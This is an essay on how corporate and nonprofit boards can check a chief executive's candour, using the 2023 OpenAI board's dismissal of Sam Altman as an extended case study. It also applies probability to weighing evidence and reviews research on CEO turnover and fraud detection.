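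One likely reason is that employees rarely benefit from speaking up. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues as writing that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was employees who could sue over false claims against the government and keep part of the money recovered. An anonymous line offers no such reward, but it can make speaking up less dangerous.

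An anonymous reporting line fails if reports go first to someone who works for the chief executive. An outside firm should receive them and pass any that concern the chief executive straight to a committee chair. A detailed complaint can still identify its author when only a few people knew the facts, so directors have to be careful about what they repeat. An empty inbox can mean that all is well or that staff are afraid, and directors can ask which in the yearly evaluation. Some anonymous reports come from people with grudges, and the chief executive cannot question an unnamed accuser. A board should therefore treat an anonymous report as a reason to look for documents and witnesses, not as proof.

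### The yearly evaluation

Confidential interviews with staff are ordinary when they are part of an annual evaluation, but they look like an accusation if a board starts them during a dispute. An outside interviewer can talk to everyone who reports to the chief executive and to some people further down, ask each the same questions, and give directors the themes without the names. Useful questions are concrete, such as "What bad news reached the board late this year?", "Has anyone discouraged you from speaking to a director?" and "What should the board know that it has not asked about?"

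In Nasdaq's survey, 75% of respondents said that their evaluation of the chief executive focused on whether he or she had met the goals in the pay plan. A chief executive could do very well on that test while hiding problems from the board. Nasdaq suggests that boards also gather feedback from the chief executive's direct reports and regularly discuss directors' own views. In NACD's survey, 54% of 173 respondents said that their board's scrutiny of the chief executive had increased over three years, and only 1% said that it had decreased.

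A sizeable minority of nonprofit boards do not formally evaluate their chief executive every year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *6 Steps Board Members Should Take When Evaluating a CEO* (2017) cites a survey that year by BoardSource, an organisation that supports nonprofit boards, in which 60% of nonprofit executives said they had been evaluated in the past year and 15% said they had never had a formal evaluation. Benham's *Taking the Mystery Out of Nonprofit CEO Evaluations* gives figures of 53% and 21%. Boards report a higher rate. In a 2015 Stanford survey cited by Leading Edge's *Boards*, 80% of nonprofit boards said they formally evaluated their executive director. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, so the gap may not mean that boards exaggerate, but chief executives should at least know whether they have been evaluated.

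These figures are getting old. BoardSource's latest findings come from a 2023 survey, and it was collecting responses for the next one in 2026 (*What is Leading with Intent?*).

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit boards skip evaluations because their volunteer directors have little time, do not know how to do one, or fear that criticism will make the executive leave. Evaluating a founder is harder still, because the founder has often picked the directors. Hiring help can solve only the lack of time and skill. A board that notices it is afraid to criticise its chief executive in case they leave has learned that it already has a problem with replacing them.

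A chief executive can weaken the interviews by choosing who takes part or by asking to see the notes. If only six people report to the chief executive, a vivid remark may reveal who made it, so the interviewer should include enough other people to hide the source. The chief executive should still hear the substance and have a chance to answer it. Interviews capture people's opinions of the chief executive as well as what the chief executive did, and some interviewees may want the chief executive's job.

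### Outside interests

Colleagues may know no more than the directors do about a chief executive's private investments. Boards usually use a register of interests, which lists the chief executive's shareholdings, board seats, large loans and family investments. The chief executive updates it whenever something changes, and directors use it to decide when he or she should take no part in a decision.

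The OpenAI case shows why a board needs a register and why a register is not enough. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt he had told them too little about his start-up investments to understand how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report also carried by Mint. The next board said it had set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and had strengthened its policy, but it did not publish the details.

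The question matters more at OpenAI than at most companies. Public companies typically bar top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures, and pay them in shares so that they gain when the company does. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI but personally holds stakes in hundreds of start-ups. OpenAI paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024. The Journal also reported that he had pledged start-up shares as security for a credit line he uses to invest in other companies.

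Most of the article is about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has held shares since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. A funding round announced in January 2025 had valued the company at $5.4 billion. Some OpenAI employees who knew of the plan were uneasy, and some stayed out of a chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

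OpenAI refused to invest, but it signed a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. The Journal's sources said Helion had cited this contract in talks with investors. The article also describes Altman's proposal that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares through his family office. The Journal said nobody had previously reported that stake.

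The article gives part of Altman's side. It describes him as recused from company decisions about Helion. He left Helion's board in March 2026, and wrote that it would be difficult to sit on both boards as the two companies began to explore working together. OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up he had helped found, and his spokesperson said he sat on its board but owned no equity. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company", but that remark does not address the conflicts of interest.

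The Journal relied heavily on unnamed sources, and nothing in the article shows that Altman broke OpenAI's rules. The refusal to invest in Helion suggests that someone at OpenAI could say no to him, or at least to that deal.

A complete register would settle some of the questions that worried the directors in 2023. They could look up whether Altman had a stake in Stoke, when he acquired it, how large it was and who held it for him. If a deal with Stoke came up, they would know to keep him out of the decision. If he had left the stake off the register, they would have clear evidence about his candour rather than a general feeling that he disclosed too little.

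But a register depends on the person it is meant to check. A chief executive can leave out an interest, hold it through a relative, or submit a list so long that nobody reads it. Directors can test the list by requiring the other side in every large deal to declare whether any of the company's officers has an interest in it. An outside lawyer can keep the full list and tell directors only about the entries relevant to a decision, which protects the chief executive's privacy and saves the directors' time.

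Even a perfect list of the chief executive's investments cannot show whether a deal is good for the company, or whether the chief executive would have proposed it without a stake. Recusal from a vote does not stop a chief executive from suggesting the deal, and the employees who assess it know whose idea it was. A company's contract to buy electricity from a supplier can raise the value of the chief executive's stake in that supplier, much as an investment can. Some conflicts do not involve a decision by the company. The Journal reported that Altman asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's board had no vote on SoftBank's investment in Helion, so a recusal rule would not have covered the request, though someone in SoftBank's position might find it awkward to refuse.

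For these cases directors need a record of who first proposed each deal, an independent valuation, and a decision by people whose careers do not depend on the chief executive. They may also decide that some holdings are incompatible with the job, which is much easier to say before appointing someone than afterwards.

### Records, and lawyers of the board's own

Directors who doubt what they have heard can look at the records. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any director examine a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the dispute goes to court, the corporation must prove that the purpose is improper. Section 6334 of the California Corporations Code goes further, giving each director of a public benefit nonprofit an "absolute right" to inspect and copy its records at any reasonable time.

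Records show what people wrote before they knew anyone would ask. They are best for testing a specific claim, such as whether a safety review took place before a launch. They are less useful for a general search because a director who asks for everything may get thousands of pages with no guide to them. Management can also be slow to respond, and a chief executive who avoids email, as Demoulas said he did, leaves few written records to inspect.

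A formal demand for records damages trust more than anything else a single director can do, short of calling for the chief executive's dismissal. Boards can avoid most of this damage by giving all directors standing access to a few important sources, such as the incident log, internal audit reports and the minutes of management's risk meetings. Directors then don't have to demand these records, and the chief executive cannot tell which document a director was worried about.

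Directors who are considering whether the chief executive should stay need their own lawyers. The general counsel's client is the organisation, but the general counsel usually works for the chief executive every day, and the organisation's regular law firm wants to keep being hired. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the audit committee of a listed company hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Other boards can give a committee the same power in its charter. Independent lawyers can tell directors what notice a meeting needs, which of them has a conflict of interest, and what it would cost to end the chief executive's contract. They can also interview employees who would not speak freely to the general counsel.

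A chief executive who sits on the board of a Delaware company can normally see legal advice given to the board as a whole, as any director can. The other directors can usually keep advice from the chief executive if they have openly formed a special committee to receive it, or if their conflict with the chief executive is already plain to everyone. If they consult a lawyer informally before either of these happens, the chief executive may be entitled to read the advice.

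The chief executive can also make the lawyers less useful by controlling their budget, or by recommending a firm that hopes for more work from the company. When the directors hire someone, the news tends to get out, and the chief executive will reasonably take it as preparation for a dismissal. A board can avoid part of this problem by choosing a firm in a quiet year and consulting it once or twice a year on ordinary matters, so that calling the lawyers is routine.

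## Building a file of evidence and testing each claim in it

Directors who have their own sources will eventually hold complaints, screenshots and half-remembered conversations about the chief executive. Before they can judge this material, they have to split it into separate claims and ask of each one who saw or heard what it describes, what else supports it, and how the chief executive explains it. OpenAI's independent directors had material like this in autumn 2023.

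Most of what outsiders know about that file comes from Ilya Sutskever, who wrote most of it and was questioned under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, was suing Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose. Sutskever answered questions from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who had an interest in making the file look damning, and from OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, who had an interest in making it look flimsy.

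### How the file came about

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. This had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to Fortune (2026), Helen Toner also traced the decision to Sutskever, who had approached her with his concerns. Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

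He sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He told Molo that he had been "pretty careful" when writing it, and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board.

Sutskever recalled that the directors, who already knew his opinion, wanted "supporting screenshots". Someone who collects support for an opinion tends to leave out messages that count against it. Directors can easily fix this by asking for both kinds of message.

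It is unclear how long Sutskever spent collecting evidence. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering it for the board. In his deposition, he described a year of thinking about Altman's removal, followed by a request for screenshots. If the Reuters version is right, an insider had been building the case long before the directors asked for one, which gave them more reason to check it.

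Reports also differ on the length of the file. According to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described some 70 pages of Slack messages and human resources documents. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* adds that these pages covered both Altman and Brockman. The two figures would be consistent if the Brockman memo ran to about 18 pages. This inference is hard to check because, when Sutskever testified, his lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo but had not given it to Musk's side.

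Sutskever sent the memo on Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. When Molo asked what would happen if it did, Sutskever could describe his worry only as "a generalized concern". The worry was reasonable, since the memo contained private messages and named several colleagues. But directors who cannot reread a document cannot compare it with the chief executive's reply, or show afterwards what they relied on. A board with its own lawyers could have asked them to keep the only copy and let directors read it in their office.

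### One witness behind most of the pages

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. When Eddy took him through the memo page by page, he identified her as the source of much of the text as well. She had given him the messages about safety reviews, her own written feedback to Altman and, he thought, a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman. She had also told him that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague who later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic.

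Some items had been passed on by more people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap, so the story was at least third-hand when the directors read it. It may be partly true. According to Mint, The New Yorker found that the incubator's co-founder Paul Graham had said in private that the partners' mistrust led to Altman's removal, though Graham and Altman both say publicly that he was not fired. Nobody could have told from the memo which version was right.

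Sutskever also included an unflattering claim, again from Murati, about how Brockman had left an earlier employer. He did not check it with Brockman, and when Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He gave the same answer about the other people named in the memo. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue in one of the most serious items, and he could not remember Kwon's job title at the time. Nor had he spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had talked to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they did.

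The file is therefore narrower than its length suggests, but not all of it is hearsay. Murati had first-hand knowledge of her own dealings with Altman. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's testimony that two members of Altman's senior team had taken concerns about his management to the board, so the directors did not rely only on Sutskever. Murati has since repeated some of her account under oath. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports her testimony that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

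When one person supplies most of a file, directors should ask what that person stands to gain or lose. Murati took a risk by complaining about her own boss, but she also became interim chief executive when he left. Nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests she wanted the job, but a board that appoints its main witness to the vacancy makes it easy for the other side to argue that the witness was after the job.

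Sutskever told the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and that he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony against its chief executive therefore went against his own interests, if it affected them at all, while his admissions about gaps in the memo helped the company. But those admissions are specific, and Yoon or Kwon could easily contradict them if they were false.

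He did not withdraw the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about one of the safety items, he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

Part of the file was about indecision and had little to do with candour. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected demands from Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In the deposition Sutskever said he thought overall that the demands were unfair and Altman should have refused them outright. Another item bore more directly on candour, and Sutskever knew half of it at first hand. He said that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about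 how the company would be run. Someone who hates conflict can give two people vague assurances that each hears as a promise, so the directors would have wanted Altman's exact words and Pachocki's account of them.

### Six allegations, graded

The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published the fullest public account of the allegations in March 2025. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that if Hagey's facts are right, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. Mowshowitz also presumes that Murati was one of Hagey's sources. If she was, a claim that appears in both the memo and Hagey's article may still rest on her word alone, and the article would add less support than it seems to. Sutskever said he had not spoken to Hagey.

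Altman has mostly replied in general terms. On the witness stand in May 2026, he would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied misleading anyone in the company, and MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The table below lists this as his general denial.

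Several of the allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review models before release. Here, "safety board" means this body, and "directors" means the members of OpenAI's own board.

The last two columns separate whether the event happened from whether Altman meant to mislead anyone. "Strong" means people with direct knowledge support the claim and a record or a second witness agrees, or the directors themselves are the witnesses. "Fair" means the evidence favours the claim but someone with direct knowledge still needs to answer an obvious question. "Weak" means an innocent explanation fits about as well. The grades are based on what is public now and assume Hagey reported the directors accurately.

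| Allegation | Source, and whether firsthand | Corroboration | Altman's reply | Innocent explanation | Did it happen? | Did he mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He said the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Directors; firsthand | Toner checked the approvals | General denial | Someone briefed him wrongly | Strong | Weak |
| He told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the safety board | Murati; firsthand for her, secondhand for the directors | The head lawyer denied saying it | General denial | He misheard or overstated a lawyer's view | Strong | Fair |
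| He let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without safety-board approval and did not tell the directors | Directors; firsthand only about his silence | A former employee testified that the test came before the review | General denial | He did not know of the breach, or thought it minor | Strong for the test, fair for his part in it | Weak |
| He did not tell the directors before OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Directors; firsthand | Board papers and emails would settle it | General denial | Nobody expected a research preview to matter | Strong | Weak |
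| He did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Directors; firsthand about his silence | Ownership documents would settle it | The arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons | He owned it on paper only | Strong | Weak |
| He told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board | Sutskever and McCauley; both firsthand | Each knows one half of the story | General denial | He read too much into a critical remark | Strong | Fair |

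Three of these allegations concern something Altman reported about another person or body. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes Toner's testimony that the directors had worried about him "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted. Such claims are the easiest to test, because someone else knows the answer. Toner checked Altman's statement that three GPT-4 enhancements had been approved and found only one approval. To go further, the directors needed to know who had briefed him and whether that person had made the mistake.

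GPT-4 Turbo was a later version of GPT-4. Murati said under oath that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth about the lawyers' clearance, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati is a good witness to what Altman told her, but Kwon, the lawyer, would have to confirm what he had told Altman. In Hagey's account Kwon denied giving the clearance, so the event is rated "strong". Sutskever had much less evidence. He filed the episode under a heading that began with the word "Lying" without asking Kwon, and admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

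It matters who was right about the lawyers, because skipping the review might have been defensible. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise harsh on Altman, says the decision "was not crazy" but objects to the misreporting of the legal opinion. David Schizer, the nonprofit governance expert on Musk's side, took a stricter view. According to Piedmont Exedra, he thought that if Molo's version of the facts was right, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

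The evidence that the India test took place is stronger than the evidence of Altman's part in it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it, according to AIChief. She added that the model posed no significant risk, but that she was concerned about the precedent. Hagey also writes that Altman allowed the launch. The directors would have needed messages between OpenAI and Microsoft to show when he learned that the review had not taken place. If he knew before a board meeting and did not mention it there, the grade for intent would rise.

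Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. This is probably among the weaker items on the list as evidence of dishonesty, though it sounds like the worst. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a type of model it had already made available, and the product became successful only later. A chief executive could honestly have thought the launch too small to report. The episode is better evidence about the reporting system, since the directors apparently had no rule about which releases management had to report in advance.

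Altman gave a specific explanation for owning the Startup Fund, which invested in young companies under OpenAI's name. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and both claims can be tested. A temporary arrangement has a start date and a planned end date, and a tax reason usually leaves behind advice from a lawyer or accountant. The fund's papers would also show whether Altman was entitled to fees or a share of the profits. If he was not, the only issue is that he failed to mention some paperwork, which would not have enriched him. That failure still matters, because directors who did not know about the arrangement could not ask these questions.

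Altman's alleged remark about McCauley is the most serious of the six because it concerns the board itself. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman was entitled to object. Sutskever himself thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported asking Toner to leave. The complaint is that Altman tried to win him over by telling him that McCauley held the same opinion, when she had not expressed it. Sutskever and McCauley were both directors, so they could test the claim by comparing what Altman had told him with what she had told Altman. Some doubt remains because, if McCauley had told Altman that she disliked the article, he might have taken it to mean more than it did. Only the two of them know how that conversation went.

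Mowshowitz argues that the directors either had a duty to dismiss Altman or are lying about what happened. This is nearly right for the McCauley episode, because the directors were the witnesses. It is much less convincing for the items that came through Murati. Directors can repeat a colleague's misunderstanding in good faith, or describe a real event correctly but misjudge the motive behind it.

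One more allegation is missing from the table because the key witness never spoke to Sutskever about it. Hagey reported that after Murati criticised Altman's management, he brought Yoon, the head of human resources, to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said that she would not share her feedback with the board. If true, this was an attempt to cut off one of the board's sources, and it may matter more for governability than anything about a product launch. But companies also bring human resources staff into meetings with unhappy executives for ordinary reasons. Yoon could have told the directors what Altman said he wanted.

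The directors had good evidence of most of the events but weaker evidence of intent. Several of the six items are not independent of one another, so together they prove less than six independent items would.

### Checks that would have taken days

None of the missing checks was difficult. The directors could have started with documents, because reading them would not have alerted anyone to the inquiry. The safety board's records would have shown which models and features it had approved, and when. The Startup Fund's ownership papers would have shown who owned it and on what terms. Toner had already looked into one set of approvals, and the directors could have used their right of inspection for the rest. They also needed the full conversations behind the screenshots, because a screenshot shows only what the person taking it chose to include. One of the three could have done most of this in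 two or three days.

The directors would next have interviewed Kwon, Yoon, Lightcap, Pachocki, Welinder, McGrew and Ryder. At an hour each, the seven interviews would have taken two directors a day, or two days with a lawyer taking notes. The directors should have asked open questions. If they asked Kwon "What did you tell Sam about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo?", he could say that he gave a qualified answer, whereas "Did Sam lie about you?" would push him to take a side. They needed only to ask Yoon to describe the meetings. A law firm interviewed witnesses about these events after the dismissal, when every witness knew the outcome.

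Last, the directors needed to put each item to Altman, which is fair to him and also the best test of the file. If he answered an item well, they could drop it. A false answer that they could disprove with documents they already had would be stronger evidence than many screenshots, because they would have heard it themselves. They could have asked most of the questions without pointing to Murati, since any director may ask a chief executive which of the year's releases went through the safety board, who decided on the exceptions, and who owns the Startup Fund. Only the items about her own treatment would have pointed to her, and the directors could have left those out.

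Sutskever testified that he did not send Altman the memo because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". According to Hagey's account, the directors also felt they could not reveal how much of their information came from Murati.

The fear had some basis. If one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had changed sides, the vote would have been three against three and he would have stayed. By the directors' account, he was already trying to get rid of one of them. Sutskever did change his mind within days, though Reuters reported that he did so because he was worried the company would collapse. Every extra interview also added someone who might warn Altman, and several witnesses worked with him daily.

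But secrecy is a reason to make the checks in a certain order, and it does not explain all the gaps. It cannot explain why records went unread, if they did, and Sutskever did not give secrecy as the reason when Eddy asked why he had not spoken to any of the people he named. He said the process as a whole "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo may have made inquiries that he never heard about.

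The directors could have kept their deliberations secret and still questioned Altman before they voted. They told him of his dismissal on a video call. They could have started that call by asking him about the safety approvals, the fund and McCauley, listened for an hour, and voted the same evening. He would have had little time to rally support, and they would have had his answers before they wrote their announcement.

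## Weighing many small pieces of evidence

OpenAI's directors had several complaints about Altman, each with a possible innocent explanation, and boards are often in this position. A chief executive can explain away one late report, but ten late reports can be far stronger evidence than one, unless they share a cause such as one unhappy witness. Simple probability shows how large the difference is.

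### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose directors suspect that the chief executive deliberately misleads them. They first need a prior, the probability they would give the suspicion before looking at the evidence. The arithmetic is easier with odds, so they would write a prior of 10% as odds of 1 to 9.

Each item in the file has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the item if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Say the directors learn from the press that the company has lost a big customer. If 80% of misleading chief executives and 40% of honest ones would let the directors find out that way, the ratio is 2. The directors multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio and get 2 to 9, or about 18%. An item with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however bad it sounds, and an item with a ratio below 1 counts in the chief executive's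 favour.

The table follows an invented file of ten items, each with a ratio of 2.

| What the board has | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Ten independent items | 1,024 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| Ten items from one witness, worth two independent ones | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The same ten, plus one independent check with a ratio of 10 | 40 | 40 to 9 | 82% |

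Ten independent items are strong evidence together because an honest chief executive would need ten separate pieces of bad luck to produce them all. If each has a 40% chance of occurring, the chance of all ten is about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 9 for a misleading chief executive.

Pieces of evidence are independent here if, once directors know whether the suspicion is true, seeing one does not change how likely they are to see another. Ten stories from the same deputy are not independent, because a deputy who has misread the chief executive, or wants the job, may be wrong about all ten. Suppose there is a one in four chance that this deputy would produce such a file about an honest chief executive. Even if the deputy were certain to produce it about a misleading one, the whole file's ratio could not exceed 1 divided by ¼, which is 4. More stories from the deputy would not raise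 that limit, but a lawyer's own note of what he or she advised could raise the directors' estimate that the suspicion is true from 31% to 82%.

Evidence can be more or less independent of the person who supplies it. A board that reads a deputy's summary of a message relies entirely on the deputy, but if it gets the full thread from the company's own system, it relies on the deputy only for the choice of thread.

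All these numbers are guesses, and the answer can be sensitive to them. If each of the ten independent items had a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, the result would be 87%, not 99%. The method is mostly useful for finding which guess the conclusion depends on, so that directors can check it.

### How sure a board needs to be

Directors can make two errors, and the threshold for dismissal depends on how much each would cost. Call the probability that the suspicion is true *p*, the cost of dismissing a chief executive who did not deserve it *D*, and the cost of keeping one who did *K*. Dismissal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, since it is a mistake only if the suspicion is false. Keeping the chief executive has an expected cost of *p* × *K*. Dismissal is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *K* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to:

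*p* > *D* / (*D* + *K*)

If a board rates the harm of a wrong dismissal at 3 and the harm of wrongly keeping the chief executive at 7, its threshold for dismissal is 30%. A board that reverses those ratings has a threshold of 70%. The one-witness file, at 31%, would barely justify dismissal for the first board and fall far short for the second. The Delaware court in the Market Basket case accepted that directors may act on a credible risk, which leaves room for thresholds below one half.

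A board with no successor ready has a high *D*. A board whose organisation could seriously harm outsiders has a high *K*, even though it will not have to pay for that harm. Directors should agree on rough values for *D* and *K* before they discuss the file, because afterwards they can very easily choose values that give the answer they already want.

A warning needs less certainty because a needless one does little damage. The same formula applies, with *K* replaced by the harm that a warning would prevent. If a needless warning does harm of 0.5 and a deserved one prevents harm of 2, directors should warn once the probability that the warning is deserved reaches 20%. A discreet test does even less harm, so the main requirement is that some result would change what the directors do, and when the probability is 2% or 99%, probably no result would.

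### How often boards dismiss

Boards seem to set a high threshold for dismissal in practice. The finance professor Lucian Taylor said in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives are fired each year, and that nobody had a benchmark for whether this was too few. Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) provides one, using a model in which directors gradually learn how able the chief executive is and bear a cost if they dismiss. He worked out how big that cost would have to be to produce so few dismissals, and found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

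Taylor attributed most of this to entrenchment rather than to any real cost to shareholders. He estimated that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, if nothing else changed. In the threshold formula, entrenched directors add costs of their own to *D*. If the true *D* is 3 and the other cost is 7, but directors add 4 to *D* for the quarrel and the embarrassment, their threshold rises from 30% to 50%. Taylor did not conclude that shareholders should abolish entrenchment, because a friendly board may help to attract a talented chief executive.

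The low rate also depends on who counts as fired. Researchers usually decide from press reports and the chief executive's age, which can mislead them because companies often present dismissals as retirements. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided this problem by not sorting departures into dismissals and retirements. They studied 2,727 departures from large and mid-sized listed US companies between 1993 and 2011. They assumed that the departure rate at companies with the best share returns would have occurred regardless of performance, and attributed any departures above that rate at other companies to performance.

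Each year, 7.7% of chief executives left in the best-performing tenth of companies, against 18.7% in the worst tenth. After adjusting for people who would have left for both performance and other reasons, poor performance led to the departure of (18.7 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7), or about 12%, of chief executives a year in the worst tenth. Across all companies, it accounts for 38% of departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, gives 55%. The usual way of classifying departures counts only about 3% of chief executives a year as forced out, so poor performance leads to more departures than the count of forced departures suggests. Some of these people chose to go, so the higher figures are not a count of dismissals.

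Jenter and Lewellen also followed 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of corporate misconduct, such as accounting irregularities or backdated share options. Over the next five years they left at a rate of 21% a year, against 12% in other years. But misconduct had no significant effect on departures when performance was very high, and the researchers concluded that boards "appear willing to forgive misconduct" in such cases. A board that does this either treats a good share price as evidence of honesty or has decided to tolerate dishonesty.

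About one in nine chief executives at 1,500 of the largest listed US companies left in 2025, the highest rate since at least 2010, according to Hindustan Times' *Companies Are Replacing CEOs in Record Numbers* (2026). That is close to the 11.7% average in Jenter and Lewellen's older sample. The pace may since have slowed. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) counted 101 departures across the world's main share indices in the first half of 2026, the fewest for a first half in nine years of records. The 2025 and 2026 figures include ordinary retirements.

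By contrast, departures over misconduct rose. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which attributed 17 exits to allegations of professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, against 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024. These numbers are small, and they would also rise if companies became more willing to give the real reason for an exit.

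### Where the prior comes from

Nobody publishes the share of chief executives who mislead their boards. The nearest figure is for corporate fraud, which researchers have to estimate because they see only the frauds that are caught.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when the scandal at the energy company Enron ruined its reputation. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine them closely, and journalists and short sellers were examining them too. The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the scandal were exposed at former Andersen clients and at other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed three times as much fraud, ordinary scrutiny must catch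 at most a third.

Their best estimate of the detection rate was 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They concluded that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%), and that 41% misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error. These shares are lower bounds, since the new auditors probably missed some frauds too.

The estimates depend on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Earlier studies of audit quality support this, though dishonest companies might have chosen Andersen for reasons those studies did not measure. The fraud is also only alleged, because the cases settled out of court and nobody established intent. The data end in 2005.

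The 10% prior in the invented example matches this estimate only by coincidence. A company can commit fraud without its chief executive knowing, and misleading a board is often not fraud. Still, a director who starts at 1% should be able to explain why this organisation is so much safer than most. Directors should also set the prior without using the contents of the file. Someone who starts at 40% because of the rumours and then treats them as evidence counts them twice.

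### Listening for lies

Directors sometimes believe they can hear dishonesty in how a chief executive talks. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested whether a computer could detect it. They extracted what the chief executive said from transcripts of 17,150 calls, held between 2003 and 2007, in which US executives discussed quarterly results with analysts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's accounts in a serious way, using four definitions of "serious". They then fitted a statistical model to predict the label from how often the chief executive used certain kinds of words, and always tested it on calls it had not been fitted to.

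Chief executives on the deceptive calls appealed to common knowledge more often, with phrases such as "you know". They used more extreme praise, such as "fantastic", and fewer anxious words. Given one deceptive and one truthful call picked at random, the model ranked the deceptive one higher 57% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

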